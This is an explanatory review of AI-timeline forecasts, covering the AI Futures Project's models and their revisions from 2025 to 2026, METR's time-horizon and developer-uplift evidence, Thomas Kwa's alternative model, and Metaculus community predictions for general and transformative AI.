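|---|---|---|
| A year's progress before the start | 0.73 | 1.04 |
| Start | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Halfway | About 3.06 | About 1.87 |
| Superhuman coder | 8.5 | 8.5 |

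The error, which titotal found by running the formula backwards, is visible in the first row. A figure of 0.73 would mean that the AI tools of early 2024 made algorithmic progress 27% slower than it would have been without AI. With the intended calculation, 60 months of progress takes about 39 months instead of 31. In the full simulation, the correction moved Lifland's median nine months later.

More broadly, titotal argued that nobody should base life decisions on a model without strong theory or data behind it, and showed that many different curves fit METR's measurements. The project agreed about the curves, but Lifland replied that people can't avoid assumptions about AI timelines when they make decisions. Someone deciding whether to go to law school, for example, relies on some view of how soon AI will change the profession, even without putting a number on it. He would rather combine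 a flawed model with judgement than use judgement alone. That is a good reason to publish such a model, but it doesn't justify much confidence in its median.

### What the corrections changed

Lifland had already revised both models in May 2025 after feedback from Peter Johnson. The project paid Johnson and titotal $500 each.

| Change in May 2025 | Time-horizon extension | Benchmarks and gaps |
|---|---|---|
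| Include diminishing returns to research | 13 months later | 8 months later |
| Make superexponential growth more likely at longer horizons | 5 months later | 1 month earlier |
| Add uncertainty about how much of progress comes from software | 3 months later | 2 months later |
| Raise software's starting share from 50% to 55% | 1 month earlier | 3 months earlier |
| Revise the growth of the research workforce | No change | 4 months later |
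| Revise the growth of compute | No change | 2 months later |
| Add a range for how quickly doublings shorten | 1 month later | 1 month later |
| New median | February 2029 | March 2030 |

The effects don't add up exactly, because each figure comes from a separate set of random simulations. The largest effect comes from accounting for diminishing returns, which the April version had left out. As an extreme example, Lifland told AXRP that an AI that made research a million times faster would still make little progress if algorithms were already nearly as good as they could be.

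Together with the interpolation fix, these changes moved the median of the time-horizon extension from August 2027 to November 2029, within months of publication and without any new evidence about AI. The probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%, which, as the AI Futures Project stresses, is still substantial. In December the project replaced both models with one that, according to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), put the full automation of coding about three to five years later than they had.

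Later measurements allow a rough test of the April model. The table shows the 80% horizons the model implies for public AI systems in November 2026, using Lifland's median inputs.

| | Constant doubling time before AI speedup | Each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|
| Published code | About 12 hours | More than two years |
| With the interpolation fixed | About 7 hours | About 40 hours |

METR's update that month estimated that the best models could complete tasks that take people about a working week, with 50% success. If the usual fivefold ratio still holds, their horizon at 80% success is about eight hours. The published superexponential case was far too fast by this measure, and the corrected exponential case is close. METR has changed its tasks since 2025, so this comparison can't rule out the corrected superexponential case. It also provides little evidence about horizons of months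 or years, where Lifland expects most of the acceleration.

### Lifland's move to 2033 and the developer trial

In July 2025 Lifland moved his median forecast for AGI from 2031 to 2033. The AI Futures Project attributes the change to the corrections and to "downlift", meaning that AI tools had made programmers slower, but does not say how much each contributed.

METR had published a trial with that result the same month. It recruited 16 experienced open-source developers and collected 246 tasks from projects they already worked on. For each task, METR decided at random whether the developer could use AI. The developers took 19% longer on tasks where they could use it. They had expected AI to make them 24% faster, and afterwards they believed it had made them 20% faster.

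The result mattered because the models assumed that AI was already speeding up research at the start. In the corrected version of the 60-month example, reducing the initial speedup from 10% to 1% delays the superhuman coder by about seven months. The formula cannot start from a slowdown because it multiplies the extra speed by a constant, so a negative number would only become more negative.

The trial was limited evidence about AI companies. The developers knew their code extremely well, which left less for an AI to contribute, and the tools dated from early 2025. The developers' mistaken impressions matter beyond the trial, because forecasters had relied on similar impressions to estimate the speedup. Jurkovic's figure of 3% to 30% for the effect of chatbots and coding assistants on algorithmic progress was one such guess.

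The experiment has become hard to repeat. By the time of Lifland's AXRP interview, METR had reported that developers were no longer willing to work without AI for the comparison. Lifland had hoped to base a future model much more heavily on measured coding uplift.

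## The AI Futures Model and its revisions in 2026

The AI Futures Project moved its forecasts to later dates in the second half of 2025, then to much earlier dates in 2026. In August 2025 Kokotajlo moved his median for AGI from 2028 to the end of 2029 after a conversation with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research. Greenblatt had thought that larger training runs and much more reinforcement learning might produce a 50% time horizon of eight hours by that summer. Horizons doubled about every 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 in 2024, but there was no large jump. By November Kokotajlo's median was 2030. Lifland moved his from 2033 to 2035 that month because of early results from a new model, according to the AI Futures Project.

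The project published the new model, called the AI Futures Model, at the end of December.

### How the December 2025 model sets the requirement

Like Davidson's model, the AI Futures Model estimates how much effective compute a milestone needs and when AI will reach that level. But it sets the requirement by extrapolating METR's time horizons, which by 2025 the AI Futures Project considered better evidence than comparisons with the brain.

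The model's main coding milestone is the automated coder. An AI qualifies if, working alone on 5% of the company's compute, it would get as much coding done as the company's human programmers would without AI. This milestone is easier to reach than the superhuman coder of the April 2025 models.

The forecaster estimates the current 80% time horizon, how fast it is doubling, and the horizon needed for automated coding. The model adds up the effective compute needed for the remaining doublings to get the compute requirement. If growth is superexponential, later doublings need less compute. A simulation then projects effective compute forward until it reaches the required level.

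The table gives a rough example of how the inputs interact, assuming that the best AI at the end of 2025 had an 80% horizon of one hour and that effective compute grows by one order of magnitude a year. It shows how many more orders of magnitude are needed to meet the requirement, which is also the wait in years if that growth stays constant. The superexponential columns use the 10% figure from the April models.

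| Current doubling time | Three-year horizon, exponential | One-year horizon, exponential | Three-year horizon, each doubling 10% easier | One-year horizon, each doubling 10% easier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.5 months | 5.8 | 5.0 | 3.4 | 3.1 |
| 4 months | 4.2 | 3.7 | 2.4 | 2.3 |

In the full model, growth in training compute may slow as companies run into limits on chips, energy and investment, while AI speeds up software research. That research depends on coding labour, computing power for experiments, and research taste, the skill of choosing directions, selecting experiments and learning from the results. As effective compute rises, AI can do a larger share of the coding, so researchers can set up experiments faster. But they still have to wait for chips to run them, and each improvement makes the next one harder to find. In most simulations, better software contributes more to progress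 towards AGI than larger training runs do.

Once AI has automated coding, the pace of AI progress depends mainly on how quickly AI's research taste improves. The next milestone is the superhuman AI researcher, which matches the best human researcher's taste and makes human researchers unnecessary.

### Where the five years came from

The project compared the new model with the time-horizon-extension model from April, using Lifland's median inputs and the old superhuman coder milestone in both. The old model gave January 2027 with superexponential growth and September 2028 with exponential growth, while the new model gave December 2031. The project broke down the gap of about five years between the new result and the old superexponential one, because the new model also has superexponential growth at median inputs.

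| Change | Approximate delay |
|---|---|
| Updated inputs, mostly for the time-horizon trend | 1 year |
| Smaller effect of AI on research before the superhuman coder | 2 years |
| Slower growth of the leading company's compute and workforce | 1 year |
| Computing power for experiments as an input to research | 1 year |

The two-year item arose because the April model left out diminishing returns to research and overestimated the effect of partly capable AI. The interpolation error that titotal found accounts for only half of that overestimate. The other half comes from the method itself, which gave early AI assistance a larger effect than the new model does, even when the code worked as intended.

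The AI Futures Project stressed that improvements to the modelling had changed its views more than new evidence had. The breakdown supports this, since the clearest effect of new data is 0.6 years within the first item, which arose because 80% horizons had grown more slowly than Lifland's old inputs implied. That figure leaves out Claude Opus 4.5's strong performance at the 50% level, which was evidence for faster progress. Most of the five-year delay would therefore have been just as justified in April 2025, so it is little evidence of whether AI progress fell short of expectations after that.

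The forecasters' own medians moved less than the model's. Lifland's median went from 2030 for the superhuman coder in April 2025 to mid-2032 for the automated coder in December. Kokotajlo's December median was late 2029. He wrote that he intuitively expected an earlier date, given how much AI coding had improved in the previous year, but was mostly deferring to the model.

### The January 2026 news reports

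Some newspapers compared 2027, the most likely year for AGI in *AI 2027*, with the new model's output at median inputs, which made the result look like a long delay to a confident prediction. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) had already added a note to *AI 2027* in November saying that 2027 was only their most likely year and that their medians were somewhat later. The *Washington Post* also compared 2027 with the new medians Kokotajlo had posted on social media.

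Kokotajlo's median is about a year later than his most likely year, so switching to the median makes his forecast later even though his view hasn't changed. The AI Futures Project acknowledged that it had not prominently displayed its old medians or its new most likely year. It also changed the default inputs on the model's website from Lifland's to Kokotajlo's so that readers would not confuse the two again.

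### The April 2026 reversal

Three months later, both forecasters undid much of the delay. Kokotajlo moved his median for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. (The starting point for Lifland is slightly earlier than his December figure.) Their medians for AGI moved about a year and a half earlier. The AI Futures Project gave four changes to the model's data and inputs:

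- It switched to version 1.1 of METR's time-horizon data.
- It added results for Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6.
- Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his from 5.5 to 4.5.
- Kokotajlo lowered the 80% horizon he thought automated coding needs from three years to one, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

The rough example above suggests that the doubling time mattered most for Kokotajlo. With superexponential growth, shortening the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 brings the date forward by 11 months, and lowering the threshold as well brings it forward by only another two. With exponential growth, the lower threshold brings the date forward by six months.

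Evidence from outside METR's tests also supported shorter timelines. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had annualized revenue of more than $2.5 billion by early February, nine months after its release. Some researchers at AI companies also kept predicting that AI would automate research even sooner than Kokotajlo expected, although the project gave these predictions little weight.

Another reason was that Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace in the scenario. At that pace, automated coding would arrive about 32 months after the scenario's publication instead of 21, around the start of 2028. Averaging the individual predictions instead of the categories gives 75%, though Lifland and Kokotajlo thought this a worse guide. They also expected progress to slow later as compute and staff grew more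 slowly, leaving aside any help from AI.

Kokotajlo's and Lifland's forecasts remained two years apart. In a comment on the AI Futures Project's blog, Lifland attributed much of the gap to intuition. Kokotajlo feels that extrapolating recent progress in coding agents leads to an automated coder in 2027 or 2028, while Lifland's instinct is that it will take longer. Kokotajlo also thinks an AI may not need an extremely long horizon. If its horizon grows faster than the length of the tasks it has to do, it can start with the shorter tasks and be ready for the longer ones when it reaches them. Lifland said he did not fully understand this argument.

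### Sensitivity to the shape of the curve

In December Kokotajlo tested how much his own date depended on superexponential growth by changing the horizon trend and leaving his other inputs alone.

| Growth of time horizons | Automated coder |
|---|---|
| Superexponential | 2029 |
| Exponential, doubling about every 4 months | 2030 |
| Exponential, at his original doubling time | 2034 |

He doubted that one could change the curve without also changing the threshold. He interpreted a one-month horizon to mean that a company should hire a person for coding tasks much longer than a month and use the AI for much shorter ones. Under that interpretation, a purely exponential trend never produces an AI that beats people at tasks of every length. Someone who prefers an exponential curve therefore needs a different interpretation of the horizon, and so a different threshold.

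Kokotajlo did not think the recent acceleration was evidence for a superexponential curve. Other benchmarks had sped up as well, including ones that nobody expects to grow superexponentially, and a better explanation was that companies had begun using far more reinforcement learning in 2024. He thought horizon growth would more likely than not slow down within a year or two, once reinforcement learning had taken up most of the available training compute. METR's November 2026 update has not shown a slowdown so far.

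Thomas Kwa had found an even wider range for the same model, from 2028 to 2049. The alternative without time horizons that he published through METR in February 2026 has eight parameters instead of 33. Its central equations are:

**share of research tasks automated = σ(v × ln(E ÷ E₅₀))**

**speedup of research labour = 1 ÷ (1 − share automated)**

E is effective compute, E₅₀ is the level at which AI can do half of all AI research tasks, v controls how quickly automation spreads, and σ is an S-shaped curve. The speedup formula assumes that AI does its share almost instantly and that people divide their time among the rest. If AI does half the tasks, the work goes twice as fast, and if it does 99%, the work goes 100 times as fast.

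Under Kwa's range for v, raising the share from 50% to 73% takes between 4.5 and 67 times as much effective compute. By the same formula, going from 20% to 99% takes between 4 and 11 orders of magnitude more effective compute. Davidson's best guess for going from 20% to 100% of all cognitive tasks is four orders of magnitude.

Kwa still gets a fairly early date because he assumes that AI could already do 25% to 50% of research tasks in January 2026. He also assumes that software efficiency was growing fivefold a year at that point and computing power 2.6-fold, which together increase effective compute 13-fold a year. With mid-range inputs, 99% automation needs about 6.3 more orders of magnitude of effective compute and would arrive in autumn 2031 at a constant pace. The full simulation has a median of 2032 and also includes slower compute growth after 2029 and the speedup from automation.

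Kwa assumes that AI never automates the last fraction of the work, that abundant AI labour on one task cannot make up for a shortage on another, and that capability does not grow superexponentially. These three assumptions push the date later. A fourth, that computing power substitutes for labour more easily than in the AI Futures Model, pushes it earlier. He found that the date depends mostly on v and on how quickly software improvements become harder to find. Both would have to be near the pessimistic end of their ranges to delay 99% automation beyond 2036.

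Kwa's result is useful evidence that an early-2030s date does not depend on time horizons growing superexponentially. But it is not independent confirmation, because he based his model on the AI Futures Model and took his inputs from other forecasts and from asking colleagues. He also doubted that the model could be tested against past data, since AI automated hardly any research before 2025.

### Coding uplift as a way to set the requirement

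In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues added two other ways to set the compute requirement, one based on coding uplift and the other on revenue, because the threshold for time horizons was unclear and superexponential growth was disputed.

A coding uplift of 1 means that AI gives engineers no help, so the simple version of the uplift method extrapolates the uplift minus one, which measures the extra speed:

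**wait = doubling time × log₂((uplift needed − 1) ÷ (current uplift − 1))**

Kokotajlo estimated that current uplift was 2, that the extra speed (uplift minus 1) was doubling every five months, and that an automated coder corresponds to an uplift of 20. The extra speed therefore has to rise from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months. This puts the automated coder in May 2028.

Kwa's equations help to explain why the extra speed might grow exponentially. Combining them gives:

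**speedup − 1 = (E ÷ E₅₀)^v**

If effective compute grows by a constant factor each year, the speedup minus one does too. At 13-fold annual growth, Kwa's range for v implies a doubling time of 5 to 14 months, so Kokotajlo's five months is at the fast end. The two quantities differ somewhat, because Kwa's equations cover all AI research and AI may be automating coding faster than the rest. But the two methods disagree mainly about how fast the speedup grows and hardly at all about the shape of the curve.

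The evidence for current uplift is poor. In a February 2026 study, METR found values from 1.04 to 1.2 but considered them too low because developers who expected AI to help were less likely to take part. Anthropic's staff gave an average estimate of 4 in an April survey. Greenblatt privately estimated 1.7 for all AI research labour, and the figure for coding alone would presumably be higher. Kokotajlo's estimate of 2 lies between these, and the forecast date depends heavily on which is right.

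| Current uplift | Doublings needed to reach 20 | Wait at 5 months each |
|---|---|---|
| 1.04 | 8.9 | 44 months |
| 1.2 | 6.6 | 33 months |
| 2 | 4.2 | 21 months |
| 4 | 2.7 | 13 months |

The doubling time comes mostly from surveys of Anthropic's staff, in which reported uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. The extra speed, which is the uplift minus 1, grew twelvefold from 0.25 to 3, doubling about every two months. The forecasters lengthened this to 3.5 months because the model in the second survey, Claude Mythos Preview, was unusually far ahead of Anthropic's long-run trend. Kokotajlo then chose five months, partly out of deference to Lifland and Greenblatt, who thought uplift was growing more slowly.

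Kokotajlo thinks staff probably exaggerate, but that this matters less for the trend unless the exaggeration is growing. The two survey figures also aren't strictly comparable, because the earlier one is a median from 30 of the heaviest users of Claude Code and the later one is a geometric mean. Small errors in the earlier figure have a large effect on the estimated trend, because so little of that figure is extra speed. If the true starting point was 1.5 instead of 1.25, the extra speed doubled every 2.7 months instead of every two.

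The method's main advantage is that its forecast depends less on the choice of threshold. The full AI Futures Model gives an uplift of 32 for the automated coder, and using that instead of Kokotajlo's 20 adds less than four months to the forecast. With time horizons, Kokotajlo had wondered whether an AI would need a horizon of one month or 100 years. Those thresholds are ten doublings apart, or more than three years at four months per doubling.

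One reader of the AI Futures Project's update questioned whether any uplift, however large, shows that a company could do without its programmers. This is a good objection, because in Kwa's equations an uplift of 20 means that AI does 95% of the tasks, and if people are still needed for the other 5%, firing them stops the work. The full AI Futures Model avoids the problem by letting the curve for automated coding level off above 100%, at 105% by default, so AI becomes able to do every task at some finite level of effective compute. The project argues that a ceiling of exactly 100% would leave people permanently better at some important coding tasks, which it finds unrealistic. Kwa calls the 105% somewhat arbitrary. The threshold of 20 is only as reliable as the assumption that AI will become able to do the last few tasks.

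### Revenue and the agreement between methods

The revenue method extrapolates the leading AI developer's revenue. In December 2025 the project had described a crude version, in which revenue starts at about $20 billion a year, grows 4.1-fold annually and reaches $100 trillion, most of the world economy, around the end of 2031. The August version ties revenue to capability, so a shortage of chips or faster research changes the forecast. Revenue had risen tenfold for every 15 points on Epoch AI's capabilities index, which was rising about 15 points a year. The forecasters expected revenue growth to slow and used medians of five- to sevenfold a year.

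The forecasters then had to guess how much a company would be earning when it first had an automated coder. A tenfold error in that guess moves the date by 14 to 17 months at those growth rates. Revenue also depends on prices and on how much computing power a company uses to serve customers, neither of which measures coding ability. Of the three methods, they gave uplift the most weight.

All three methods gave Kokotajlo nearly the same date, which he took as a reason for slightly more confidence. Progress had also reached about 75% of the pace in *AI 2027*, which pointed to mid-2027. But the three methods use the same projections of compute and research, and the same person chose all the inputs. Lifland and colleagues admitted they might have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views, although they tried not to look at the results while choosing inputs. Lifland had seen the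 simple uplift model's results before he set his inputs for that method.

The August medians for the automated coder were slightly earlier than April's.

| | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Brendan Halstead |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Late 2029 | Mid-2032 | – |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 | – |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 | January 2029 |
| August 2026, 10th to 90th percentile | January 2027 to April 2030 | June 2027 to October 2070 | January 2027 to January 2050 |

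Halstead, who had joined the forecast, thought the model was too confident. With his inputs, it gave a 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030, which he lowered to 60%. He thought poor judgement or misaligned behaviour in AI systems might limit uplift even if their technical skill kept improving.

### Doubts about training compute as a measure

The August update also corrected how the model converts trends into a compute requirement. The code had assumed that current progress was about as fast as it would be without AI assistance. As AI began to help, this assumption made the estimate of effective compute growth too low. Each doubling of the time horizon therefore seemed to take less effective compute than it did, so the estimated requirement was too low and the forecast date too early.

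The AI Futures Project wrote that treating training compute as a single number that determines capability "seems increasingly fraught". Its website now displays Epoch AI's capabilities index by default, but the underlying model still uses effective compute and converts it to the index with a straight line on a logarithmic scale. The forecasters set that line so that the index is currently at 161 points and growing by 15 points a year.

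The requirement in the 2026 model is a distance along a trend, which makes it much less like Cotra's. She estimated a number of operations that a developer could in principle compare with an actual training run. At 15 points a year, Kokotajlo's 21 months would put the automated coder at about 188 points. Restating that distance in orders of magnitude would not change the date or reveal anything more about the size of the training run. A forecaster can therefore no longer check the requirement by asking whether a given number of operations sounds like enough.

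### The November 2026 update

Less than three months after the August forecasts, METR's assessment of Anthropic led the project to revise them again. METR had guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration at Anthropic. Lifland and colleagues therefore used a 1.7-fold speedup, which is 80% of a doubling on a logarithmic scale. Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive of the three, had given less than a 4% chance of a speedup that large by November. The methods' close agreement in August was thus a poor guide to their accuracy.

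All the forecasters now thought a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. In August Kokotajlo had given a 50% chance of that happening before 2029. They also gave probabilities from 35% to 65% that AGI would arrive before 2028. The new dates came from several methods:

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| AI Futures Model, keeping only simulations that match the 1.7-fold speedup | February 2027 |
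| Research taste, extended at its recent pace | July or September 2027 |
| Growth in the uplift gained per point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| Anthropic's record of how much research it has automated | Late 2027 |
| Staff's reports of their own uplift | Mid-2028 |

The February date is the least reliable because fewer than 4% of Kokotajlo's simulations had a speedup that large. The result therefore depends on extreme combinations of inputs that nobody chose for this use. In the median case, the AI of September 2026 already had the research taste of a typical human researcher. When the forecasters also required a speedup of 1.2 in May 2026, which implies slower growth since then, the date moved later. They described their analysis of why the model had failed as highly preliminary.

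Critics accepted much of the measurement but doubted the conclusion. Tadepalli (2026) suggests in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* that Anthropic may have greatly increased its computing power for experiments. A company has good reason to give its researchers more chips when they become more productive. According to a model of Greenblatt's, doubling experiment compute relative to its trend would by itself speed up progress 1.24-fold. This is a plausible partial explanation, but it accounts for only about 30% of a doubling in the speed of progress on a logarithmic scale. To explain half, experiment compute would have to be about three times its trend level.

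Tadepalli also considers the reported uplift implausible. He had calculated that making each researcher seven times as fast would account for most of the acceleration. But if AI had that effect, Anthropic should prefer losing 98% of its researchers to losing its best AI models. When OpenAI asked its own researchers about a similar trade, the median answer was to give up 40% of their team's headcount to keep the latest models. Tadepalli converts this to an uplift of about 1.3, far below seven, though this probably understates the total effect of AI because OpenAI asked about the gain over an older model, GPT-5.2, instead of over having no AI.

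The step from a superhuman AI researcher to AGI is also uncertain. Tadepalli points out that METR's assessment concerns only AI research. It gives no reason to change the view that AI will be slow to learn other work because data from outside AI research are hard to collect. Google DeepMind's return to the top of public benchmarks is further evidence that AI assistance does not yet determine which company leads, since Google DeepMind's reported research automation looked more like OpenAI's than Anthropic's.

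In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 slightly below 50%, and would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He argues that forecasters should have made much of this revision months earlier, because Anthropic and OpenAI had already described how fast their internal work was moving. The AI Futures Project had given such statements little weight in April. METR's assessment was stronger evidence because outsiders had examined the company's records, but both METR and Anthropic's researchers were still very unsure how to interpret them.

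## Metaculus community forecasts

The forecasters discussed so far published their reasoning and chose their own inputs. On Metaculus, anyone can sign up and submit a forecast, with or without an explanation, as Metaculus' *Less Noise, More Truth* describes. By mid-2026, about 1,900 people had forecast when the first general AI system would arrive.

Each forecaster enters a probability distribution over dates. Metaculus combines these into a "community prediction" based on the median forecast, with more weight on recent forecasts. The site also shows the middle half of the combined distribution, which runs from the date by which the event has a 25% chance of happening to the date by which it has a 75% chance.

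A median limits the effect of a few extreme forecasts. It also gives each user one vote, and *Metaculus and medians* quotes a complaint that an expert can't place a larger bet than a stranger who is guessing. Users earn scores for accuracy only after a question resolves, and they can't lose money because Metaculus is not a prediction market.

### What the two main questions ask

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded Metaculus, opened the question on "weakly general" AI in January 2020. The question on the first general AI system followed that August. Both require one unified system that can pass four tests, but the second question's tests are harder. *How would we evaluate if an AI is an AGI?* lists the easier tests, and *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a copy of the second question on the forecasting site Manifold, lists the harder ones.

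| | Weakly general AI | First general AI |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Convince judges that it is human, at the level of the Loebner Silver Prize | Pass a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, in which judges try to expose it |
| Knowledge | 90% on Winograd schemas, multiple-choice questions that take some knowledge of the world | 90% on average, and at least 75% in every subject, on a large set of exam questions |
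| Technical skill | A score in the 75th percentile on SAT mathematics, from images of the pages | 90% of interview-level programming problems, at the first attempt |
| Action | Explore all 24 rooms of the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play | Assemble a complicated model car from written instructions |

AI is transformative because of its effect on the world, which neither list mentions. A system could pass all four of the easier tests without changing the economy much. The harder list comes closer, but AI that automated scientific research could be transformative without being able to build a model car, and a robot that could build one might be too expensive to have much effect.

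Metaculus has a separate question on transformative AI, with about a tenth as many forecasters. In July 2025, *When will we have transformative AI?* (2023) had a median of June 2037, a middle half from August 2029 to May 2059, and an 11% chance of a date after 2100. The median was May 2040 in a copy that Longterm Wiki saved in February 2026. By June 2026 it was June 2039 on Metaculus, still two years later than in July 2025. Over roughly the same period, the median for general AI moved 20 months earlier, from July 2032 to November 2030. Using the general-AI median as a forecast of transformative AI therefore gives a date more than eight years earlier than Metaculus' median for transformative AI.

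### The dates since 2023

Most of the figures below come from saved copies of the question pages, so they show the forecast when each copy was saved and may miss swings in between. The ranges in brackets are interquartile ranges.

| When | Weakly general AI | First general AI |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-2023, after GPT-4 | January 2026 | – |
| December 2024 | December 2026 (September 2025 to October 2029) | January 2032 (July 2027 to April 2043) |
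| February 2025 | – | April 2030 (October 2026 to April 2038) |
| August 2025 | April 2027 (January 2026 to June 2030) | July 2032 (November 2027 to December 2041) |
| Late October 2025 | October 2027 | June 2033 (October 2028 to June 2045) |
| January 2026 | – | November 2033 |
| March 2026 | – | September 2032 |
| Between May and October 2026 | September 2027 (September 2026 to November 2029) | November 2030 (March 2028 to October 2036) |

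The 2023 figure comes from The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*, which reported that the date had moved about 25 years earlier since the start of 2020. Over the roughly 27 months from mid-2023 to October 2025, the median date for weakly general AI moved 21 months later. It jumped about seven months between August and September 2025, from 19 April 2027 to 21 November 2027.

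The general-AI median has swung more widely. It moved 21 months earlier between the December 2024 and February 2025 copies, 43 months later over the following year, and then three years earlier. The latest median is only 14 months earlier than in December 2024, and seven months later than in February 2025. The middle half has narrowed from nearly 16 years in December 2024 to about eight and a half, mostly because the 75% date moved from 2043 to 2036.

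### What moved the median

Metaculus lets users list "key factors" and vote on them, but the votes leave little record of forecasters' reasons. In late October 2025, the top factor under Aguirre's *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) was a Chinese war over Taiwan, with 27 votes, followed by an AI enrolling at an arts university in Vienna, with 22. Factors about reliable agents, computing contracts and delays to power supplies had one vote in total. Most explanations of changes in the median therefore come from observers who match those changes to events.

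Rob Wiblin gave the best-known explanation in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines*, recorded for 80,000 Hours in January 2026. He attributes the shift to earlier dates at the start of 2025 to OpenAI's first reasoning models, o1 and o3, and the excitement around them. Sam Altman said OpenAI knew how to build AGI, Demis Hassabis thought it was three to five years away, and Dario Amodei expected a "country of geniuses" in two or three. Many people also hoped that training on mathematics and code, where a computer can check the answer, would make models better at everything else. Earlier training in following instructions had carried over to other tasks surprisingly well.

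That hope faded during 2025. Models became much better at mathematics and programming but still couldn't reliably book a flight. Wiblin thought that more than two thirds of the improvement in reasoning models came from letting them think for longer. The world had enough chips to increase thinking time from nothing to a minute, but not from one minute to a hundred. Reinforcement learning also seemed to need a lot of compute. A model may write hundreds of pages and learn only whether the final answer was right, and Toby Ord estimated that this might be a millionth as efficient as learning to predict text. AI still didn't learn on the job as a new employee does, and workplaces had changed less than demonstrations had led people to expect.

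Wiblin illustrates the change with the Metaculus median for general AI, which moved from July 2031 at the start of 2025 to November 2033. His starting figure lies between those in the December and February copies, so he took it while the median was still falling. Measured from the February low, the later move was one and a half times as large as the one he gives.

The timing fits Wiblin's account of reasoning models well. It fits less well with the role he gives *AI 2027*, which came out in April 2025, after the median had reached April 2030. By August the median was more than two years later. The scenario may have kept the median early for a few weeks, but it can't explain the original fall. Wiblin was not very confident in his explanation, because AI companies have repeatedly found something new to scale up when an old method stopped producing gains.

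The forecasts also did not match measured progress. Wiblin points out that Epoch AI's capabilities index rose quickly throughout this period, and that GPT-5, which the public saw as a disappointment, was on trend. If capabilities grew steadily while the median forecast moved by more than three years, forecasters were mainly changing their minds about what the progress meant.

Opinion had shifted again by the time Wiblin published his January argument. Over the winter, programmers discovered that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete substantial projects alone. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, recorded that July, Wiblin withdrew part of his argument because Redwood Research had found that the cost of having AI do METR's tasks stayed at about 3% of the cost of a person, even as the tasks got longer. Longer thinking was therefore not making AI uneconomic. He moved his own forecast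 earlier by about one year and thought that was typical of people who follow AI closely. The Metaculus median moved earlier by three years. Some of the Metaculus change may be a correction of the previous year's pessimism, and some may reflect events after July, since the latest copy of the forecast could date from as late as October.

Professional forecasters changed direction at about the same times. FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* compares published forecasts from 2023 to April 2026. Metaculus, Kokotajlo, Lifland and others moved their forecasts later during 2025, and everyone in the comparison who updated between January and April 2026 moved earlier. FutureSearch adds that good forecasters shouldn't be able to predict which way they will revise next, since anyone who can should make the revision now.

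### Asking the crowd about compute

Metaculus has come closest to asking for a compute requirement with a January 2023 question, *Before the first year in which GWP growth exceeds 30%*. It is about the largest training run before the world economy first grows by more than 30% in a year. That growth rate is about ten times the usual one and close to Cotra's definition of transformative AI.

| When | Median | Middle half | Forecasters |
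|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | 1.5 × 10^29 FLOP | 7 × 10^27 to 1.6 × 10^31 | 7 |
| February 2026 | 3.7 × 10^29 FLOP | 1.4 × 10^28 to 9 × 10^31 | 7 |
| June 2026 | 5.5 × 10^30 FLOP | 4 × 10^28 to 1.1 × 10^39 | 8 |
| July 2026 | 1.9 × 10^30 FLOP | – | 9 |

Only nine people contributed to the forecast. Between February and June 2026, the number of forecasters rose by one, the median estimate rose 15-fold, and the 75th percentile rose by seven orders of magnitude. The July 2026 figure is nearly 4,000 times the compute used in the largest known training run.

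These are also physical operations, so comparing them with Cotra's requirement means assuming a date for the run. If algorithmic efficiency triples every year, a run of 1.9 × 10^30 FLOP in 2030 would be equivalent to about 10^35 FLOP with 2020 algorithms, almost exactly Cotra's median. The same run in 2035 would be equivalent to 243 times that. The largest run before the economy takes off may also be much larger than the one that first produces transformative AI, because companies would keep training bigger models in the meantime.

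An older question, *How many FLOPS for human-level AGI?* (Aguirre, 2019), was meant to collect estimates of the speed needed to *run* a human-level system. The median estimate from 122 Metaculus forecasters was 1.1 × 10^17 operations a second, and the middle half of the estimates spanned five orders of magnitude. Cotra had assumed 10^16. Using the Metaculus median in her formula would raise the training requirement about tenfold, before allowing for the extra data a larger model needs.

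Nobody can work out a compute requirement from the forecast date for general AI alone, because the date also depends on how fast effective compute grows. In mid-2026 the median date was a little over four years away. Over that period, effective compute would grow by 4.7 orders of magnitude at 12-fold a year, but by only 1.7 at Cotra's old rate of 2.5-fold. Two forecasters who assumed these different rates could therefore give the same date while their compute requirements differed by a factor of nearly a thousand. Others may have picked a date without thinking about compute.

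Some forecasts of the largest training run have been tested against outcomes. In one round of Metaculus' *What will be the maximum compute (in petaFLOPS-days) ever used*, the median was equivalent to 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP and the outcome was 1.2 × 10^24. In Metaculus' *What will the most expensive AI training run be*, the median cost was $128 million and the outcome was $178 million. Both outcomes fell within the middle half of the forecast distribution. These results are respectable, but they test whether people can project spending and chip supply, not whether they can estimate how much compute transformative AI needs, which is the hard part of a compute-based forecast.

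### Who answers, and how well they have done

People who choose to forecast AI on Metaculus probably expect it sooner than most. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* reports that, on a similar question in 2022, recruited superforecasters (people with excellent records on other questions) gave a median of 2060, and AI experts gave 2046. The Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 report, *Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines*, gives a median of 2050 for AGI among its expert panel. The report counts AGI as having arrived when most of the panel agree that it has, but this different milestone probably doesn't fully explain the gap of nearly twenty years from the Metaculus forecast.

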